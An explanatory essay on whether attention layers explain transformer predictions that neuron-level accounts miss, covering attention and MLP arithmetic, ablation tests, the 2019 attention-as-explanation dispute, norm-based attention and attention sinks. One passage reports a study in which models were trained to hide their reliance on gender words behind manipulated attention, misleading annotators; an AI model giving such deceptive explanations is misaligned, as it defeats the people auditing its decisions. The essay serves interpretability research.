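# Whether attention layers explain what neuron-level accounts of transformer predictions miss

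## Attention layers, MLP neurons and how each reaches the output

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A transformer stacks two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word of a text to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, transform the information at each word, and each consists of thousands of small units called neurons.

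Researchers often explain a transformer's prediction by listing the MLP neurons that contributed most to it. They want the list to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its prediction, and not merely plausible, meaning that it convinces people. In *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) found that switching off all but one of the neurons under study left most predictions of three small models unchanged. They attributed this to the attention layers and cited Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter's 2019 defence of attention as explanation. Whether they are right depends on what attention and MLP layers compute and how the result of each reaches the output.

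### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, the embedding: a list of 512 numbers in the original transformer, and of many thousands in large models today. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention layer and every MLP layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is just the embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this for layer i as

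r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a is the attention output, m is the MLP output and r⁽⁰⁾ is the embedding. In the standard arrangement the MLP layer takes its input from the stream after the attention layer of the same block has added its part, so even the first MLP layer works on material that attention has already changed.

The models discussed here process text from left to right and make their prediction from the stream at the last position. They usually predict the next token, but Yu and colleagues trained theirs to choose among a few labels, using a small classifier on the last token's vector. The arithmetic below applies to both cases.

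### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel (eight in the original transformer). Take one head that is about to update position i, and let xⱼ be the stream vector at position j. The head multiplies xᵢ by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position by another learned matrix, W_K, to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key is a matching score for that position. The head divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With all queries stacked in a matrix Q and all keys in a matrix K, the whole step is

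A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Vaswani and colleagues included the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the training signals through the softmax almost vanish. In left-to-right models, the head also sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a share of zero.

So far the head has only settled where to look. To settle what to bring back, it multiplies each xⱼ by a third matrix, W_V, to get a value vector, averages the value vectors using the shares in A, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, which brings it to the width of the stream:

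head output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices, which determine which positions supply information, are separable from the value and output matrices, which determine what that information is. They also show that the outputs of a layer's heads add together. The original description joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but this is algebraically the same as each head adding its own vector to the residual stream, so it is meaningful to ask what one head contributed.

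The word "attention" can now mean three things, and a good deal hangs on which one a writer has in mind.

- An attention weight is a number, Aᵢⱼ: the share, between 0 and 1, that position i gives to position j.
- An attention output is a vector, the one that a head or a whole layer adds to the stream. It depends on the weights and also on the content gathered.
- An attention layer is the component itself, with all its heads and matrices.

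Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that attention weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.9 on a position whose transformed value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues describe running a model twice on the same input, recording the weights the first time and treating them as constants the second time. With attention frozen, the layer still moves content between positions, but the second run doesn't explain why the weights have the values they do. Evidence about weights is therefore not automatically evidence about layers. The 2019 dispute was about weights, whereas switching off MLP neurons leaves entire attention layers running.

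### An MLP layer as a sum of neurons

An MLP layer takes the stream vector x at one position and computes a set of activations, one number per neuron. In the older designs each activation nᵤ is the dot product of x with the neuron's input weights, plus a constant, passed through a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, ·). Each neuron also has a write direction wᵤ, a vector that training has fixed and that stays the same for every input. The layer's output is

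MLP(x) = Σᵤ nᵤ wᵤ + b

where b is a bias, a constant vector. Only the activations vary from one input to the next. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offers an interpretation that many later papers adopt: the input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the write direction is the value stored under that key.

Newer models mostly use gated MLP layers, which multiply two projections of x to get the activation. The layer's output is still a sum in which neuron j contributes its activation times a fixed vector, as Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. Many newer models also drop the bias. Where there is one, it matters for the experiments to come, because the layer still adds it to the stream when every activation is set to zero.

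An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The original transformer, for example, has 2,048 in each layer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) gives the example of a ten-layer model with 3,000 neurons per layer, where every token receives 30,000 small updates, only a few of them with high weight.

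Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The MLP layers, the embedding and the final step that turns the stream into scores all work on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can at best learn which token tends to follow which. Adding MLP layers without attention would make the guess more elaborate, but it would still depend only on the last token (and perhaps its place in the text). Attention layers are therefore necessary by construction for any prediction that depends on earlier words, whatever the neurons do. The claim that attention explains such a prediction is informative only if it means more than that attention was necessary.

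### The output score as a sum

To get the score of a candidate token or label, the model takes the dot product of the last position's final stream vector with a vector u that belongs to the candidate. Since the stream is a sum, the score is one too:

score = embedding·u + Σ attention outputs·u + Σ neuron contributions·u + Σ biases·u

Ferrando and colleagues describe reading each term as that component's direct contribution, which they call direct logit attribution (a "logit" is such a score). Before the final step, the model normalises the stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the terms add up exactly only if one holds that factor constant for the input in question. Only differences between scores affect the prediction, so researchers usually break down the lead of one candidate over another.

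Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by giving "Prize" a high score. The version here uses invented numbers and a simplified neuron that responds only to "Nobel". Its stream has two dimensions. The first records that "Nobel" came earlier, and the second records how far the score for "Prize" exceeds the score for a rival, "treaty".

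The embedding of "Peace" is (0, −1), so on its own it favours "treaty". The head's matching scores for "Nobel" and "Peace", after division by √d, are 1.39 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The value and output matrices map "Nobel" to (5, 2) and "Peace" to (0, −0.5). The attention output is therefore 0.8 × (5, 2) + 0.2 × (0, −0.5) = (4, 1.5), and adding it to the embedding of "Peace" changes the stream to (4, 0.5).

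The MLP layer has two neurons. Neuron A subtracts 1 from the first dimension and keeps the result if it is positive, so its activation is 3. Its write direction is (0, 1). Neuron B takes a quarter of the first dimension and also keeps the result if it is positive, so its activation is 1. Its write direction is (0, −0.5). The bias is (0, 0.5).

| Component | Direct contribution to the lead of "Prize" |
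|---|---|
| Embedding of "Peace" | −1.0 |
| Attention head | +1.5 |
| Neuron A | +3.0 |
| Neuron B | −0.5 |
| MLP bias | +0.5 |
| Total | +3.5 |

In the table, neuron A's direct contribution is twice the head's. If the head adds nothing, however, the stream stays at (0, −1), both neurons fall to zero, and the lead becomes −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the model predicts "treaty". Removing the head therefore lowers the lead by 4.0 points. Only 1.5 of these were the head's direct contribution, and the other 2.5 came through the neurons, which are inactive without the head's output. If one removes that output but holds the two neurons at their old activations of 3 and 1, the lead is 2.0 and the model still predicts "Prize". A list of neurons can thus describe the last step correctly but omit the head that activated them.

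Neurons in real models show the same dependence on attention heads. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, measured how strongly each head's output lines up with the input weights of neurons that promote a particular token. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, they found a neuron for the token "number" that one head activates in phrases like "debuted at number one" and another head activates in phrases like "account number". Heads in later layers also depend on earlier neurons, because they compute their queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains those neurons' output.

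The direct terms can also mislead because an early head may show a large direct contribution that a later one cancels. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads have added.

### Ablation, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Removing the head in the example was an ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with another value to see what changes. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input.

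The choice of ablation method can change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and that a model may never have encountered a zero there in training. If it hasn't, its behaviour after zero ablation may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal conditions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts. In the "Nobel Peace" model, zeroing both neurons leaves "Prize" with a lead of 1.0. If each neuron has an average activation of 1, mean ablation leaves a lead of 1.5.

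Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are ablation tests of an explanation. A set of components is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all other components are ablated, and comprehensive if ablating the set changes the prediction.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed both measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that consist of words picked out from the input. Their graded scores measure how far the probability of the predicted answer falls when the chosen words are removed, or when only those words remain. Yu and colleagues applied the tests to neurons, using zero ablation, and replaced the graded scores with a yes-or-no check of whether the predicted label stays the same. Studies of circuits, which are subsets of a model's components proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour, use similar measures, also graded. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation and call their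 measures faithfulness and completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness, when only the circuit is left intact, and 0 on completeness, when the circuit is removed.

The yes-or-no version can give odd results. Suppose the explanation of "Prize" is neuron B alone. Keeping B and zeroing A leaves "Prize" with a lead of 0.5, so the prediction doesn't change and B passes as sufficient, even though it pushes towards "treaty". Suppose instead that the explanation is neuron A, the largest term in the table. Zeroing A still leaves "Prize" ahead, so A fails as comprehensive, even though removing it cuts the lead from 3.5 to 0.5.

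## The 2019 dispute over attention weights as explanations

By 2019, researchers often printed a text with each word shaded by its attention weight and offered the shading as the reason for a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) listed half a dozen papers that made claims of this kind, and acknowledged that one of the two researchers had made such a claim himself. They tested the idea and concluded that attention weights mostly don't explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. As the double negative in the title indicates, they argued that Jain and Wallace had not proved their case, which is a weaker claim than saying that attention does explain predictions.

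### Two premises

Jain and Wallace want to know whether attention weights indicate why a model made its prediction. If they do, two things should hold.

1. A word's attention weight should agree with other measures of how much that word matters to the prediction.
2. Different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, the alternative weights are as good an explanation as the original ones.

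Jain and Wallace open with a negative film review. The model attends heavily to the word "waste" and gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They then construct attention weights that fall on the word "was" instead, and the output stays at 0.01. The two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction, so Jain and Wallace consider it misleading to highlight either.

### One attention layer on a recurrent network

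The main component of these models was a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory), which is a recurrent network, not a transformer. It reads the text word by word in both directions, updating a running state in each, and joins the two states at every word. This gives each word t a hidden state hₜ, which can carry information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then assigns each hidden state a weight αₜ and takes the weighted average. This layer has one set of weights for the whole text, whereas each attention head in a transformer has a separate set at every position.

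For a two-way classification, the output probability is

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ) = σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ), with sₜ = θ · hₜ

where θ is a learned vector and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The second form is a rearrangement of the first. It makes plain that the attention weights affect the output only through a weighted average of one score per word.

Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven two-way classification tasks. Two of them, SST and IMDb, involved classifying the sentiment of film reviews. SST's sentences average 19 tokens and IMDb's reviews average 179. Two more used hospital discharge summaries of around 2,000 tokens, one to detect diabetes and the other to tell chronic from acute anemia. The rest used news articles, newsgroup posts and tweets. Jain and Wallace also trained models on question answering and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one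 sentence follows from another.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace used two established measures of a word's importance. The gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input. Leave-one-out deletes the word, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. They used Kendall's τ to compare each measure's ranking of words with the ranking by attention weight. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

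Attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out. On the two-way tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes, and the average between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On IMDb, the two averages were about 0.37 and 0.30. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

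Jain and Wallace then replaced the BiLSTM with a simple feed-forward encoder, which transforms each word's embedding separately. On the same two-way tasks, the average τ with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. The correlation with leave-one-out rose too, by about 0.375 on average. They suspect the correlations were lower with the BiLSTM because each of its hidden states may reflect every word in the text, while a heatmap assigns the state's whole weight to one word.

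The formula above supports this diagnosis. In the feed-forward model only sₜ depends on word t, so with frozen attention the gradient of the weighted average with respect to that word's input xₜ is

αₜ · ∂sₜ/∂xₜ

and a word with a small weight tends to have a small gradient. In the BiLSTM every score can depend on word t, and the gradient becomes

Σⱼ αⱼ · ∂sⱼ/∂xₜ

When a model mixes information between words before applying attention, a word with almost no weight can still matter a great deal through the hidden states of its neighbours. The feed-forward model doesn't mix words this way, so some of the better agreement between its attention weights and other measures of word importance follows from its design. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate the mixing with a vector at the word "movie" of which only 80% comes from "movie"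 and the rest from "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector doesn't mean that "movie" alone was important.

It is less clear how much the weak correlation proves. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, that no one can say exactly how strong the agreement should be, and that many irrelevant words may add noise to τ. In their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report that Neely and colleagues later found only slight agreement among several established attribution methods and concluded that agreement is the wrong test. The test assumes that one of the methods is already nearly ideal, as Chaszczewicz (2023) explains in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. This objection is weaker for Jain and Wallace's own models, where gradients and leave-one-out agreed fairly well, though both measures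 could still be wrong.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. They then took the median change in the output, measured by total variation distance (TVD), which for a two-label task is the change in the probability of either label. The median was very small for many texts, even where one word had held a large share of the attention. For the film review it was 0.006.

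They also searched, separately for each text, for adversarial weights: weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). Their measure of the difference between two sets of weights α and α′ was the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m), with m = (α + α′)/2

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when the two sets put all their weight on different words. For a significant number of texts the search found weights close to this maximum.

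The diabetes task was an exception, because changing the weights did change the prediction when the model had detected diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those summaries almost conclusively indicate diabetes, so shifting attention away from them changes the prediction sharply.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a search so often succeeds. Suppose three words have scores of −6, −4.6 and −3.2. If all the weight is on the middle word, the weighted average is −4.6 and the output probability is 0.01. If half the weight is on each of the outer words, the average is again −4.6. No word receives weight in both cases, so the JSD between the two sets of weights is at its maximum, yet the outputs are identical.

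Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. They also acknowledge that a prediction might have several good explanations, but argue that the model should then highlight all of them.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results. They call those experiments convincing and direct their criticism at the tests with altered weights.

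Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that the layer that computes attention weights was trained together with the rest of the network, and each depends on the other. Jain and Wallace ignored this dependence when they replaced the weights by hand, one text at a time. They never showed that any trained model would produce the alternative weights, so those weights can't be treated as a real model's explanation of its prediction.

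Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that an explanation need not be the only one. A two-way classifier reduces an IMDb review to a single number, and the average review has 179 attention weights that can be adjusted to produce that number. With so many weights and a separate search for each review, it would be surprising to find no alternative set. They point out that randomly shuffling the weights much less often left the output unchanged in question answering on CNN news articles, the most open-ended of the original tasks.

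In that task, in other words, shuffling the weights usually did change the answer.

An experiment can settle the objection about free-standing weights by training a complete model to attend elsewhere and checking whether its predictions survive. The objection about exclusivity depends on what an explanation is for. Equally effective alternatives weaken the claim that the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste", but not the claim that the weights are one helpful view of the model.

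### Four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that nobody had measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. They proposed four tests and ran them on six of the two-way tasks, leaving out the tweets because some were no longer available. The model was again a single-layer BiLSTM with one attention layer. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall for the positive class and has a maximum of 1.

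The simplest test was to fix the attention weights to be equal for every word and retrain the model. If the learned weights matter, performance should drop.

| Task | F1 with learned weights | F1 with uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

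On the last three tasks, the learned weights made little or no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news tasks from the later tests but kept SST as a borderline case. Even with uniform weights, the attention layer still passes the average of all the hidden states to the output, so a small drop in F1 doesn't mean the model could do without the layer.

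Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained the standard model with eight different random seeds, which set its starting parameters, to see how much the attention weights vary without deliberate manipulation. On SST they varied surprisingly little. On the diabetes task, the weights for patients without the diagnosis already varied a good deal from run to run, which makes the large adversarial changes there less impressive. But this variation may also count against attention as an explanation. In their conference slides, Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention should be hard to manipulate if it is to be a faithful explanation, and they warn that the weights might explain predictions badly if trained models can have different weights but make much the same predictions.

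The most demanding test answers their own objection to hand-made weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an entire adversarial model, a, to imitate the predictions of the base model, b, while attending to different words. For each text its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term penalises predictions that differ from the base model's, and the second rewards attention weights that differ from the base model's. The constant λ sets the balance between them. For each task, the table gives the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose weights differed from the base model's by an average JSD of at least 0.4.

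| Task | Base F1 | Adversary F1 | Change in predictions (TVD) | Change in weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These are complete trained models whose attention differs substantially from that of the originals, yet they predict about as well. On IMDb, a larger λ raised the JSD to 0.615, near the maximum, while F1 stayed at 0.905. On the diabetes task, a comparable change, to 0.646, cut F1 to 0.690.

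For each task, a curve plots the change in predictions against the change in weights. A curve that climbs early means that even modest changes to the weights make the imitation less accurate, which favours attention as an explanation. A convex curve, which stays low for a long stretch and climbs late, favours Jain and Wallace. Most of the curves were convex, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say that this supports the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate. SST was the least favourable to attention as an explanation, because the weights could move almost without limit while the predictions hardly changed, and uniform weights did better than the trained adversary. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also show that the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated the effect, since it found far more distant weights than any trained adversary did for the same change in predictions.

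Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test was whether the attention weights carry information that another model can use. They built a small classifier, which they call a diagnostic MLP, that processes each word independently of its neighbours. They trained it with fixed attention weights and compared its F1 scores for weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
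|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small classifier did better with the base model's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself on all four tasks, though only slightly on SST. It did poorly with the adversary's weights on every task except anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute that exception to the data set's mostly positive examples and handful of indicative words, which left the adversary's weights closer to the base model's than on the other tasks.

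This is their best evidence that trained attention captures real associations between words and labels, but it is weaker evidence about how the BiLSTM reached its predictions. The small classifier processes each word without context, but its attention weights come from a model that processed the whole text, so they may carry some of that context. Although the adversary's weights are useless to another classifier, the adversary did use them to make its own predictions.

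### Faithful and plausible explanations

The dispute is partly about whether an explanation must be faithful or only plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of an AI system that forecasts rain and explains that the god of thunder is angry. An explanation about cloud formations would be more plausible. But if the system really does base its forecasts on the god of thunder, its own explanation is the faithful one, and its designers badly need to know about it.

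Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if one wants only plausible explanations, alternative weights are no objection, and the right test is to ask people. Neither paper did so. If one wants faithful explanations, they grant that it makes sense to demand exclusivity, because attention analysis doesn't capture how a model gets from input to output when the model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction. Their own adversaries come close to meeting that condition, so they say the results should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. In their later account, they add that how well attention works as a faithful explanation depends on the task, and they advise against any general verdict.

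Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put almost no attention on gender words while still relying on them. Annotators saw the influence of gender in 66% of predictions when shown the original attention, and in none when shown the manipulated attention.

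Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to two different assumptions, which they call the prediction assumption and the model assumption. Jain and Wallace rely on the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under the model assumption, two models with the same predictions but different attention weights are a counterexample to the faithfulness of attention, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries as a way to construct one. They also list Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper among those that cast doubt on attention as a faithful explanation.

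The model assumption is open to question, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse it. Two networks can perhaps reach the same answer by different routes, as people can, especially if one was trained to attend to different parts of the input. Each set of attention weights might then be faithful to its own model. Jacovi and Goldberg think a search for counterexamples will rule out almost any explanation method, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

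### What the 2019 experiments covered

All of Wiegreffe and Pinter's results come from binary classification of English texts, using one attention layer on top of a recurrent network. They did not test a transformer, switch off neurons or remove attention heads. Their diagnostic MLP is a separate classifier, not one of the MLP layers inside a transformer. They limit their claims to recurrent networks in the abstract, and leave question answering, natural language inference and translation to future work.

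The choice of task may matter as much as the choice of network. Bibal and colleagues report an argument by Vashishth and colleagues that when a model reads a single text, as in sentiment classification, attention only gates each hidden state. In tasks that relate two texts, such as inference or translation, altering the learned weights significantly hurt performance. If this is right, all of Wiegreffe and Pinter's results come from the kind of task in which attention weights can explain the least. Later researchers studied the question in transformers and got mixed results.

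Some later papers credit the 2019 reply with more than it contains. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of experiments on attention heads, write that Wiegreffe and Pinter "demonstrated that head ablation can validate attention's explanatory value". Wiegreffe and Pinter did not ablate any heads. Their closest test used uniform attention weights, which leaves the attention layer running. Kadem and Zheng also say that Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that causal intervention is necessary. Wiegreffe and Pinter actually argued that one intervention, replacing a trained model's attention weights by hand, was a poor test, and that a fair test must retrain the model.

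The same review wrongly credits Jacovi and Goldberg with arguing that ablation-based explanations meet the criteria for faithfulness. They describe sufficiency and comprehensiveness as other researchers' measures, and say they don't necessarily endorse the assumption behind those measures. Chaszczewicz describes the exchange more accurately, saying that trained adversaries exist but are less extreme than the hand-made ones, and that the experiments neither establish attention as the only faithful explanation nor rule it out as an explanation.

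Yu and colleagues make a milder version of the same mistake when they cite Wiegreffe and Pinter for the view that attention weights meaningfully affect a model's predictions. In that paper, replacing the learned weights with uniform ones lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on three of the six tasks.

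## What attention weights show in a transformer

The 2019 models had one attention weight per token. BERT-base, a 2018 Google transformer used in much of the later research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which produce 1.44 million weights for a text of 100 tokens. Explaining a prediction with these weights requires choosing some heads or combining them all, and the 2019 papers give no guidance on how to do either.

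The way the weights are computed may matter too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) estimated how much information each hidden state carries about the output, and checked whether the states with the highest weights were the most informative. Additive attention, an older form that scores words with a small neural network, did better on this test than the scaled dot products that transformers use. But the models tested, like the 2019 ones, had a single attention layer, so this is only weak evidence about transformers.

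### Positions that hold mixed information

In a transformer, as in a BiLSTM, the vector at a position soon reflects other words as well as its own. The first layer is the only one where an attention weight connects positions that each hold just their own token.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT. They took the vector eⱼ at position j after a given layer and calculated how strongly it responds to a small change in each input embedding xᵢ. The share of token i in position j is then

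cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the gradient. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

The later weights still carry some meaning. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, and could pick out the right token from the same text 93% of the time. So the vector at the position of "movie" can usually still be matched to "movie", even though by this measure of mixing most of what influences it comes from other positions. The amount of mixing also depends on how it is measured. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) reports less mixing than earlier work had suggested, once the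 analysis includes the part of the stream that bypasses attention.

### Many sets of weights for the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights that left a prediction unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that such weights nearly always exist for a transformer head if the text is long enough.

A head's output is Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ), where αⱼ is the attention weight on position j and f(xⱼ) is the vector at that position after the value and output matrices have transformed it. If each weight changes by a small amount δⱼ, the output stays the same when Σⱼ δⱼ f(xⱼ) = 0, and the weights still add up to 1 when Σⱼ δⱼ = 0. The vectors f(xⱼ) span at most as many dimensions as the head has, which is 64 in BERT, so there are at most 65 independent conditions. With more than 65 tokens, there are more unknowns than conditions, so a nonzero solution exists. Softmax weights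 are always positive, so every sufficiently small multiple of this solution keeps them from becoming negative. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore produce the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-made weights applies here too, since the proof doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce the alternatives. The alternatives may also be very close to the original weights, particularly when one token has nearly all the weight. The proof does establish that a head's output doesn't determine a unique set of weights. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, the heads appear to concentrate on the separator, a marker placed after each passage in the input, but this concentration disappears in the effective attention.

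### Large weights on small vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) offer a simpler correction in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A token adds the vector αf(x) to a head's output, so they measure the length of that vector, ‖αf(x)‖, instead of the weight α alone.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, a comma and the word "Paris", and the residual stream has two dimensions. The numbers are invented. The last column shows the direct contribution to the score of a candidate whose vector u is (0.6, 0.8).

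| Token | Weight α | f(x) | Length of f(x) | αf(x) | Length of αf(x) | αf(x)·u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Paris" | 0.2 | (4, −3) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0 |

A heatmap of the weights would highlight the comma. But "Paris" adds a vector two and a half times as long, so it changes the stream more. In the last column, the comma ranks above "Paris" again, because the vector from "Paris" is at right angles to u and adds nothing directly to this candidate's score. It could still affect the score by activating neurons in later layers. The norm-based measure corrects the weights for the size of the vectors they multiply, but it doesn't show which prediction the result favours.

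Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. For separator tokens, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the tokens that received the most weight tended to have the shortest vectors, and the two effects largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). Common words also tended to have shorter vectors, which reduced their contribution. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and hardly any with attention weight.

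They then used a German-to-English translation model to find which German word each English word attends to, and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, using norms instead of weights cut the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, an existing word-alignment program. This shows that norms match a sensible idea of translation better than weights do, but it is weaker evidence that they reflect how the model chose its words, because the reference alignment comes from outside the model.

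### Attention sinks

In left-to-right language models, the mismatch is most visible at the start of the text. Many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) count a head as having a sink if its average weight on one position exceeds 0.3. On 64-token Wikipedia texts that began with the usual opening marker, 93% of the heads in Llama-2-7B had a sink at the first position, as did 98% in Mistral-7B and 99% in Llama-3.2-3B. Such short texts favour high counts, because evenly spread attention gives each token more weight than it would in a longer text.

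A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to gather. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that sink tokens often have value vectors close to zero. A head can therefore put its weight on them and leave the residual stream almost unchanged, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that models learn sinks because sinks prevent too much mixing between positions.

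Kiya and colleagues found that attention sinks form partly because the first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself. When they removed the opening marker and forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer, a sink appeared at that token, though only weakly in Mistral-7B.

| Model | Heads with a sink at token 1, normal run | At token 16, normal run | At token 16, forced to attend to itself |
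|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 0% | 74% |
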